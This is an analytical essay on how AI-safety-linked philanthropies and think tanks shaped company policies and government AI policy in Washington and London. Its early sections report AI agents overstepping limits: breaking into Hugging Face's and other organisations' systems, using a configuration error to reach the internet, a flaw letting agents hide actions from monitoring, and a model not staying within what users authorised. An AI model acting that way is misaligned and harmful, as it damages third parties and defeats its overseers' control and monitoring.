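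In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not make its models safe enough. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that a new version dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By then Karnofsky had joined Anthropic, where his work included this policy.

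Commercial interest easily explains the change, but someone sincerely afraid of AI could also have made it, reasoning that if one company pauses, a less careful one will go first. James Miller described the same prisoner's dilemma between countries. A sincere company would still work hard for rules that bound everybody, and would pause if it had the lead and lacked the safeguards. Its willingness to pause is difficult to check, because people can disagree about how large a lead must be to count as significant. In late September 2026, for example, Anthropic's best model was five points ahead of OpenAI's on the Artificial Analysis index.

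### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. The attack was already public by then, and any company whose software had attacked another business would have had to do something, so the pause is poor evidence that OpenAI's leaders believed in AI risk.

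Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during faulty tests going back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. To its credit, Anthropic reported itself, but only two weeks after Hugging Face had drawn attention to the subject. Records of when its staff first learned of the breaches would help show whether it acted out of conscience or caution. If they knew in April, outside pressure was the main reason for the disclosure.

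OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company contained the problem itself and the known damage was slight, so the pause looks more motivated by genuine worry than the first one did, although OpenAI was already under investigation over Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving training into offline environments and setting the company's strongest models to look for ways out. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. The day before the announcement, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier review had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.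 OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

A pause of less than two weeks is a small sacrifice for a company of OpenAI's size. The pause would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had announced beforehand what would trigger it and let someone else decide when it could end.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In September Amodei asked the AI industry to slow the improvement of its models. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months, and he believed that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every leading company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally an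 agreement that included China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Altman promised to match this, and Alberto notes that Musk and Hassabis also expressed support.

Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, which supports a commercial reading. A reputation for caution may attract investors, and an agreed limit on speed would suit a company that was already ahead. Anthropic also did not slow down unilaterally, and it released a stronger model that same month. Against this reading, a chief executive takes a risk by telling investors that his industry's main product is improving too fast, and evaluators with real access could embarrass him.

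Amodei's second essay, in November, proposed principles for legislation. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei treats them as a minimum and opposes a broad federal law that would override stricter state rules. This is some evidence that he believes what he argues, since one weak national law would probably be cheaper for Anthropic. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, and that by racing towards superintelligence it induces others to race too. Amodei replies, in effect, that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders could judge this claim if Anthropic listed the decisions, with dates and how much revenue or lead it expected to lose from each.

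### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), says the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised. OpenAI found this in its own tests and lost a product it could have sold, just after Anthropic had moved ahead.

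Even so, a leader who had never heard of Bostrom might have made the same decision for commercial reasons. Customers will not want an agent that does things they haven't allowed, and after the Hugging Face attack, another could have brought lawsuits and new laws. There would be clearer evidence that OpenAI's leaders believed in the risk if they held back a model that customers liked, that had harmed nobody, and whose danger only the company's own researchers had noticed.

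## What did these networks do in Washington and London?

The theory of change depended on governments as well as companies, because laws apply to every AI laboratory, whether or not its leader worries about AI risk. In Washington and London, people connected with Open Philanthropy and FHI trained specialists, funded jobs, gave evidence to committees and drafted policies. Some of this work began years before ChatGPT, so when politicians became interested in AI in 2023, they could easily find people who had already thought about its dangers.

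### Matheny's route to the White House

Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, was unusually well connected in the American government. *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), on Congress's website, lists jobs at Oxford University and the World Bank before he ran IARPA, the intelligence research agency. According to CSET, he also co-led the national plan for AI research that the White House published in 2016. In 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland. When Open Philanthropy funded CSET in 2019, officials had already been listening to Matheny for years.

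Much of CSET's work was on subjects that national security officials already cared about, and people could agree with it without knowing arguments about AI risk such as the paperclip example. One team studied how the United States could attract enough scientists and engineers to lead in AI. CSET also sent the Department of Homeland Security comments on how long foreign students should be allowed to stay.

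Matheny led policy on technology and national security at the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports, based on released government records, that he hired Ben Buchanan, the head of a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his White House work, although Open Philanthropy had funded his previous employer.

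Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China. The government announced the main limits in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so at least one major AI policy from this circle did not depend on the public excitement that followed. It is much less clear that AI risk motivated the policy. Officials who only wanted to keep the Chinese army from getting better computers would have supported it too, and it did not restrict what American laboratories could build.

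Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner, though critical, concedes that his ties to CSET do not show that its donors told him what to think, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

### The first fellows

Open Philanthropy also wanted to help people much less established than Matheny. In 2021 it advertised a Technology Policy Fellowship, which would train specialists in AI or biotechnology and pay for them to work in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank.

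Similar fellowships already existed. TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2021 Congressional Innovation Fellows* describes a programme that had been placing technologists in Congress since 2015, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science ran a similar one. In answers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website run by CEA, Muehlhauser and the new fellowship's organisers explained how theirs differed. They were "particularly excited" about applicants who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies, especially AI. Applicants were asked on the form how their plans fitted Open Philanthropy's goals. The organisers expected much of the benefit to come later, from fellows who went on to spend part of their careers in government.

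Open Philanthropy announced 15 fellows in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. According to Open Philanthropy, the programme cost $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow including training and administration.

Some of the ten AI fellows came from organisations concerned with AI risk. Di Cooke had worked at CSER and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Hadrien Pouget at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Others had different backgrounds, which suggests that Open Philanthropy did not select fellows strictly for their views on extinction. Krystal Jackson had worked on bias in AI and as an organiser for Data for Black Lives, and Michael Yang had studied how to make algorithms fair. Max Katz, an astrophysicist from the chip company Nvidia, joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich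 and supported the Senate's AI Caucus.

### The Horizon fellowship

Remco Zwetsloot ran the programme for Open Philanthropy, then turned it into a separate charity, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he traced its origins to his time on the team that launched CSET, where he helped with recruitment. He met people who understood AI very well but had no policy experience. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire a policy specialist and teach them the basics of AI. He wanted to send the technical people somewhere to learn about government, but found few programmes that would take them.

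Horizon gives its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how policymaking works and how to write for officials. They then talk to offices that might want them. If a fellow and an office choose each other, Horizon pays for the fellow to work there full-time for one or two years. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot kept the pay well below what technology companies offered because he wanted people who would later accept a government salary.

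When the reporter asked him for highlights of the first year, he chose a fellow who had helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests and masks. The placement was useful, but we can't learn anything about AI policy from it. He may have picked it partly because it was uncontroversial, since the interview took place a few weeks after *Politico* had made Horizon's AI fellows national news.

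### What *Politico* found

In October 2023, while Congress was discussing how to regulate AI, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy's money paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the investigation for *Fortune* in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

The choice of offices was more striking than the number of fellows. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, was relying on Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to help him write AI legislation, and each of the three had a fellow working on AI or something closely related. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had helped produce a plan for licensing AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two committees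 involved in AI rules.

*Politico* reported where the fellows worked and who paid. It also described them as part of a network that was pushing Washington to focus on the long-term risks of AI, and reported critics' fears that this would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner. The evidence that the fellows were pushing Washington in this direction is weaker, because a list of placements does not show what any fellow advised or whether a senator followed the advice. Senators who work on AI are the most likely to want an AI specialist, so we would expect fellows in their offices even if Horizon had no political aims.

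Lazzaro went further and wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". That charge is unfair as a description of the funding, at least for the first class of fellows, because Open Philanthropy had published their names and host offices the year before, including Heinrich's. Still, a voter who phoned Heinrich's office might not have known that a foundation paid one of the staff.

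Lazzaro reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, about 26 times the $2.66 million that Horizon spent in its first year as an independent charity. But the companies' lobbying covered many subjects besides AI, and a fellow working in a senator's office can talk to the staff without having to request a meeting, as a lobbyist must.

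### Horizon's answer

Lazzaro's summary contains no reply from Horizon, Open Philanthropy or the senators. Zwetsloot answered many of the same criticisms in his interview. He said that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on, that Horizon took no positions on policy, and that it refused money from donors who wanted to influence particular decisions. He added that former employees of large AI companies were not necessarily allies of those companies, since some were very critical of them.

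Zwetsloot also said that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the beginning. It may well have left the daily work to him, but it had told the first applicants that it preferred people who shared its focus. This gave applicants a reason to sound worried about the long term.

Horizon later told the Washington Examiner that its fellows and donors had a wide range of political views. The newspaper's article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which supports the claim about fellows. The newspaper also found that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation.

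The claim about donors is harder to check. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists about $30 million in gifts between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of this. Another 59 per cent of the total came through donor-advised funds, which don't have to disclose whose money they pass on, so it is unclear whether that money came from a few people or hundreds.

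The Examiner also reported on Senator Jim Banks, who in 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and his office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence law, but the final law left it out. Many people worried about AI risk liked the policy, but nothing on record connects the fellow to it.

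### How a placement can turn into policy

In outline, the method had four steps:

1. **A trained person is available.** Horizon finds somebody who understands AI and teaches them how an office in Washington works.
2. **An office lacks expertise.** A senator's staff have to cover everything from farm subsidies to submarines, and may have nobody who can explain how a language model is trained.
3. **Somebody else pays.** The office gets a specialist for a year or two without giving up another member of staff.
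4. **A proposal is ready.** When AI suddenly becomes urgent, officials may have only weeks to produce a bill or an order, and a detailed draft from someone they trust saves them a lot of work.

The third step relies partly on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and other organisations. The outside employer sometimes bears the cost and is sometimes reimbursed, as Buchanan's was. Lazzaro and the Examiner say the Act also covers fellows in Congress.

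The office remains in charge and can reject a fellow, give them other work or ignore a memo. But a senator who doesn't know much about AI has trouble judging whether an adviser has left something out. A fellow could affect what the senator thinks is important by writing accurately about bioweapons for a year and never mentioning discrimination in hiring.

A fellowship's effect can continue after the placement ends. The Examiner found that two fellows who had worked on export controls, one for a House committee and one at the Commerce Department, received offers to stay in government. Horizon wants this to happen. Zwetsloot said that the government needed its own permanent experts and that fellowships were too small to meet the need.

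The first three steps are well documented because Horizon and Open Philanthropy publish much of the information. Evidence for the last step is scarce because offices rarely reveal who wrote the first draft of a policy. The best evidence comes from RAND.

### RAND and the executive order

Matheny became RAND's president in July 2022. RAND has advised the American government since the 1940s. Its *How We're Funded* lists more than 380 funders, with governments paying for most of the research. RAND's reports reach officials who might never read one from a new organisation with "existential risk" in its name.

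Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a $5.5 million gift in April 2023. Open Philanthropy says Matheny could spend it as he chose, and that he used it for a policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* adds $10.5 million in October, for purposes that included a new centre on China. Muehlhauser recommended both gifts. Letting Matheny decide how to spend $16 million shows how much Open Philanthropy trusted him, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to trace the money to particular work.

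President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It covered discrimination, privacy, workers, immigration and other subjects, but the part that mattered most to people worried about AI risk was in Section 4, on safety and security. It required companies training the largest models to tell the government about the training, how they protected the models from theft, and what they found when they tested them for dangerous abilities.

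The order applied this rule to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if the company trained it mainly on biological sequence data. A common way to estimate the number of calculations is

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and the tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. A model with 1 trillion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens would need

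6 × 10¹² × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ calculations,

which is just under the limit. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the company would have to report it. No publicly known model had crossed the line when Biden signed the order, so the authors were preparing for the next generation of models.

### How much of it did RAND write?

Accounts differ on RAND's part in the order. According to the Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting a few days before Biden signed it that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a major executive action expected the following week. In December *Politico* reported that a senior RAND scientist and several colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4. RAND's spokesperson said RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in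 drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) also quotes him saying that RAND exists to do research and share it.

The details of *Politico*'s report and the spokesperson's reply come from a hostile letter that Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Matheny in September 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz accused RAND of an "outsized role" in the order and of helping the Biden administration censor Americans. He noted that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, less than six weeks before Biden signed it.

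This evidence is useful, but it doesn't show who had each idea first. RAND may have persuaded the White House, or the official may have told senators about proposals the White House was already considering. Cruz also made some mistakes, such as calling Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, when Moskovitz and Tuna provide most of its money.

The accounts agree that RAND contributed to the order but differ over how much. Helping officials is a normal part of RAND's work, and the main objection in this case is its connection with companies the order covered. When Biden signed the order, Matheny was one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to choose some of the company's directors. Tasha McCauley, who was then on OpenAI's board, had a part-time post at RAND. Cruz wrote as if Matheny were still a trustee, but Anthropic says he left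 in December 2023, after the order was complete, to avoid conflicts with RAND's work on policy.

Open Philanthropy's money reached RAND at about the same time, but it probably did not pay for much of the work on the order. Training was half of the first gift's stated purpose, and the second gift came in the month Biden signed the order. The Senate letter asked RAND to name everyone who had worked on the order and everyone whose pay had come from another organisation. Publishing those names and the drafts would settle most of the argument.

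### New groups arrive

Other groups soon began working on AI policy alongside RAND and CSET. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several that had appeared within a few months. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published research on reducing the risks of the most capable systems. Its parent organisation had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance. The AI Policy Institute, whose founder had once been active in effective altruism, had already met two dozen lawmakers and was promoting opinion polls to journalists. Americans for Responsible Innovation was about to start, with money from its co-founder. The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy also funded, had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

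Some of these groups asked for limits on AI, openly lobbied Congress and used public opinion as an argument, all of which Karnofsky had avoided in 2016. Open Philanthropy did not fund all of them, so the field in Washington no longer depended entirely on one foundation's view of what was prudent.

### London before 2023

Seven years earlier, on 24 March 2016, FHI researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt had given evidence to the House of Commons science committee, according to the University of Oxford. The committee then recommended a standing commission, which would have advised the government on "any regulation required on limits to [AI's] progression". This was a bold idea for 2016, when Open Philanthropy thought that regulating AI would probably do no good.

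Bostrom spoke to a House of Lords committee in October 2017. The committee wanted more doctoral places, and it wanted anyone applying for public money for AI research to show that they understood how others might misuse it. This requirement would have affected every university laboratory that applied, including those that had never thought about AI risk. Bostrom had also led a seminar for Bank of England staff. A parliamentary group on AI quoted Allan Dafoe, the head of FHI's governance programme, when it asked ministers to pay more attention to other countries.

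All of this was public and routine and took few resources, and committees invite hundreds of witnesses. FHI had become known in Westminster, but it had no equivalent of Matheny inside the government.

### The taskforce

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million (about $125 million) for a Foundation Model Taskforce. That was more than a third of what Open Philanthropy had granted for work on AI risk since its programme began. At first ministers described the taskforce largely as a way to build up Britain's own AI industry and help public services use AI.

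Safety soon became much more prominent. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street, and the statement afterwards mentioned "existential threats". All three had attended FLI's Asilomar conference in 2017, so they had heard the arguments long before they made them to Sunak.

In June Sunak put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of the taskforce. In April Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for companies to slow down the race to "God-like AI". The essay was already public when Sunak chose him, so the appointment is a clear sign that the government now took the most extreme dangers seriously. Hogarth reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary, which let him hire faster than most civil servants can.

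Sunak also relied on Henry de Zoete and Matt Clifford for much of the work. De Zoete advised him on AI in Downing Street, and Clifford, who had co-founded a company that helps people start businesses, helped organise an international summit on AI safety.

The government renamed Hogarth's team the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and gave it a seven-member advisory board. Christiano and Bengio, who already had ties to Open Philanthropy, were members, and Clifford was vice-chair. The other four were the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, two more national security officials and a senior doctor. The taskforce also hired outside groups to help it test AI systems, including the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals (now METR), which had started inside Christiano's research centre.

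The British route differed from the American one. The prime minister wanted expertise quickly, and a large share of the people with experience testing AI for catastrophic dangers belonged to a small, donor-funded field, so nobody had to spend two years as a junior fellow in a minister's office first. *Politico* also investigated the British side, as Matsakis mentions, and traced the growing influence of groups linked to effective altruism in both countries.

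### Bletchley

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models and named loss of control as one of the concerns. FLI's 2015 letter had been milder and less direct.

The declaration did not bind anyone to any specific action. Several governments and leading companies reached a more practical agreement that governments should help test new models before release. China was not part of this agreement, and companies could withdraw at any time. Sunak also announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute.

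The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, used her visit to announce an American institute of the same kind. She also tried to widen the subject, speaking of threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. The Senate letter quotes her telling reporters at Bletchley that "one of the greatest threats to democracy is mis- and disinformation". Her remarks do not fit the idea that one network had taken over both governments' agendas. American officials had listened to both RAND and civil rights groups, and their policy addressed concerns of both.

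### What was left by 2026

Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. RAND researchers had warned in an April 2024 paper, which Cruz quoted in his letter, that a new president could overturn the order, and they had advised Congress to consider passing laws instead. Congress enacted neither the order's reporting rules nor Blumenthal's licensing plan.

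In June 2025 Trump's administration dropped the word "safety" from the American institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute kept the job of testing models for dangers to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Some of the chip rules outlasted the order. The Examiner says that the Trump administration rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", but the rule it withdrew in May 2025 was a worldwide licensing scheme that Biden had issued that January. The controls on China dated from 2022. They had support in both parties because they appealed to people who wanted to stay ahead of China, whatever those people thought about AI risk.

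The organisations that supplied people and research also survived the change of government. Open Philanthropy kept supporting RAND. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025. By then RAND had received six gifts worth $32 million for work on AI and related subjects, including $6 million that Open Philanthropy gave to RAND's technology and security centre. Open Philanthropy also lists $14 million for biosecurity. Matheny was still RAND's president in October 2026 (RAND, 2026).

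Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* carries a notice that the foundation no longer runs the programme, but the Horizon Institute for Public Service has grown. In an early 2026 job advertisement, Horizon said that more than 80 fellows had taken up posts since 2022 and that it was placing another 35 that year. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) encouraged students to apply for the 2027 class. The administration that had cancelled Biden's order could still use people who understood AI, and Horizon had been careful to place fellows with both parties.

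Britain's institute has kept more of its original purpose than the American one. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change probably disappointed people who cared about those subjects, but it made little difference to anyone who had joined because of AI risk.

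The institute has also done much of what Bletchley's organisers hoped for. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, to see whether they could help with biological research, hacking and software development. It was still testing the most capable models in 2026. The companies took part voluntarily, and Parliament had not given the institute the power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

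## Would governments have turned to AI safety without them?

Britain's summit, its testing institute and Biden's executive order all came within a year of ChatGPT's release, and people from the networks worked on all three. Their involvement doesn't show the networks caused them, because several other things in those months could have pushed governments the same way.

### Rival explanations

More than one of these explanations can be true, but each predicts something different.

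| Possible main cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| New models: ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 | Governments everywhere act soon afterwards, including those with few ties to the networks |
| Public warnings: an open letter in March 2023, another in May, and statements by Hinton and Bengio | Officials begin to talk about extinction after a warning and not before |
| Lobbying by the heads of laboratories | Governments change course after meeting them, and demand little that the companies dislike |
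| Competition with China | Limits on exports and money for domestic AI, with few restrictions on domestic companies |
| The networks' own work | Policies match earlier proposals, and the people behind them were in government before November 2022 |

### Britain's change of mind

Officials gave most of the credit to the technology. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Ministers are unlikely to write that a think tank persuaded them, but the public reaction was certainly large. ChatGPT gained over a million users in five days, according to TIME (2023).

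ChatGPT's release can't explain Britain's policy by itself. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a white paper from March 2023, four months after the release, in which ministers wrote that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action in response to foundation models". By 24 May, Sunak was discussing "existential threats" with the heads of three AI laboratories.

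Ministers evidently became more worried in those two months. GPT-4 was only two weeks old when the white paper came out, and officials needed time to see what it could do. Hogarth published his essay in April, and Hinton left Google in May. But white papers take months to write, so some ministers may already have been more worried in March than the text showed.

### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It also asked for new regulators, a certification system and rules on who pays when AI causes harm. The signatories included Musk, Russell, Hogarth and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

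No leading laboratory paused, but the letter got politicians' attention. Ritchie and colleagues note that the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited it in Parliament when he argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate, observes that much media attention turned to long-term risk and human extinction after the letter. The timing is consistent with the letter having caused this shift, but GPT-4 had come out eight days before the letter, so their effects are hard to separate.

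### The extinction statement

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it. Like FLI's 2015 letter, it contained no specific requests, which made it easy for the heads of competing companies to sign.

Some accounts overstate the statement's influence. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak asked the three laboratory heads in Downing Street why they had signed it, but that meeting took place six days before the statement came out. He may have seen an advance copy, or TIME's two sources may have mixed up the dates. Either way, the statement's publication did not put existential threats on Sunak's agenda, because the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in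 AI* (2023), published on the day of the meeting, already mentions them.

It could still have affected what he did next. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) says policymakers were "in a state of panic" when he announced the summit in June, and links that panic to the statement.

Both letters were public, but they relied on relationships built in private. Musk, Russell and the three laboratory heads already knew FLI from its conferences. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022. The letters are therefore partly evidence of the networks' influence, but they also show that going public could achieve things that years of private meetings had not.

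### What the laboratory heads wanted

Accounts of the Downing Street meeting differ. Sunak told The New York Times, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), that the three men said AI was improving faster than even they had expected. Ritchie and colleagues write that the men argued Britain could lead an international summit. In TIME's account, Sunak surprised them by raising the risks himself after a polite talk about the economy. Sunak has reason to remember leading the discussion, and the companies have an interest in saying they asked for oversight.

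Later events are better evidence. The companies agreed to give the British government "early or priority access" to their models, and officials asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake, according to TIME.

This is what we would expect if the companies had a lot of influence. It doesn't show that testing was their idea, because a company that only wanted to avoid interference would probably have preferred no government testers. Lobbying is a better explanation for the limits on the institute than for Britain's decision to set it up.

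### Competition with China

Rivalry with China explains the chip controls well. Ritchie and colleagues describe the October 2022 rules as an expansion of restrictions from Trump's first term. They suggest the American government may have been anticipating ChatGPT, but give no evidence.

Fear of falling behind China explains the safety measures much less well. A government worried only about that would hardly have made its own companies report their largest training runs, or invited Chinese officials to Bletchley, as Sunak did over objections from his own party. Bradley's *When Rishi met Elon* quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called it "a major achievement" to get China and the United States to sign the same statement.

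### What the EU and China did

The EU and China offer a rough comparison because they had much weaker ties to the networks. The EU's ties were not negligible, since Tallinn had sat on a European Commission expert group and FLI had lobbied on the EU's AI Act.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots and other generative AI on 11 April 2023, seven weeks before the extinction statement, and the final rules took effect in August. They required companies to uphold "core socialist values", use lawful training data and undergo security assessments if their services could influence public opinion. The regulator had issued rules on AI-generated media a few days before ChatGPT came out, so its regulation of AI did not begin as a response to ChatGPT.

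The EU had started even earlier, in 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT, European lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that might pose "systemic risk". At first they defined these as models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the limit in Biden's order.

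Ritchie and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for the most capable models was growing fourfold each year. At that rate, the time between the largest models reaching the European limit and reaching the American one would be

log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years.

Japan chaired the G7 group of rich democracies that year. According to Lawfare, AI had not featured centrally at the two previous summits, but ChatGPT helped bring about the group's "Hiroshima AI Process", which produced a code of conduct for developers. The code covers tests for "self-replicating" models, a typical concern of the AI risk field. This doesn't show that Japan developed that concern independently, because Britain and the United States were also in the G7.

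The comparison strongly suggests that governments would have acted on AI in 2023 without the networks. It also shows that governments can act on AI without addressing catastrophic risk. China mostly extended its control over information, and the EU added to a law about product safety and fundamental rights.

### Did the networks affect what governments did?

A combination of causes explains these facts better than any single cause. New models made politicians want to do something, and the networks influenced what they did. An August 2023 article reposted by Low (2023) described this situation in Washington, where "knowing you're going to do something" and "knowing what that something is" were "two different things". Officials who have decided to act but have no plan are likely to use one that somebody else has already written.

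The testing institute most clearly matches earlier work. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic published a paper proposing that governments themselves measure and monitor the abilities of AI systems. Clark later praised the British institute, but said that two years earlier he would have thought such a body "highly likely to go extraordinarily wrong". The summit had a different origin. In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested a global meeting in London on the ethical use of AI, in a report that treated superintelligence as a distraction from more ordinary problems.

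The compute threshold is a weaker match. Researchers connected with the networks had studied computing power for years, but a prominent paper on regulating "frontier AI" came out only in July 2023. It proposed rules for the few most capable models, which would not affect most companies. Two months later, the British government renamed its taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ritchie and colleagues write that the idea "proved useful enough to gain currency", but one of those colleagues, Anderljung, was the lead author of the earlier paper, so he is partly judging his own work. Governments might have chosen a similar limit without that paper, because the size of a training run is one of the few things a regulator can measure before a model exists.

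The evidence on staff is mixed. Ben Buchanan and the first Open Philanthropy fellows were in Washington before ChatGPT was released. In Britain, Nitarshan Rajkumar may also have started before then. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that he had advised the technology department and its predecessor for two years when he left in August 2024, but according to press reports from 2023, he started in April of that year. Hogarth took his post only after the government had become interested in safety.

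Britain is still the strongest evidence of the networks' influence, because its policy changed so much. For years ministers had concentrated on bias and on how people used AI, and had avoided regulating the models. Boris Johnson warned the United Nations about "pink-eyed terminators" in 2019, but no policy followed. Without the networks, Britain would probably have done something about chatbots in 2023, but it probably would not have set up an institute that year to test whether they could help make biological weapons or escape human control.

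### The adviser behind Biden's order

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led work on Biden's order, listened to a different set of people. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile based partly on two interviews with Reed, describes his spring 2023 meeting with Tristan Harris and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit Reed had helped set up. They told him that society had lost its first battle with AI, over social media, and that a second was starting. Reed said the meeting hardened his view of the danger. He worried especially about cloned voices, and said the White House was "just as worried about what scammers can do" as about home-made bioweapons.

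The White House had also published a 73-page *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It dealt with problems such as algorithms that unfairly deny people credit. Barack Obama spoke to company leaders, campaigners and academics to inform the administration's approach, according to ABC News. Reed said in an interview carried by Fortune (2023) that fake pictures of Biden and his dog had alarmed the president. The two men also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and Reed said that Biden "saw plenty more to worry about" afterwards.

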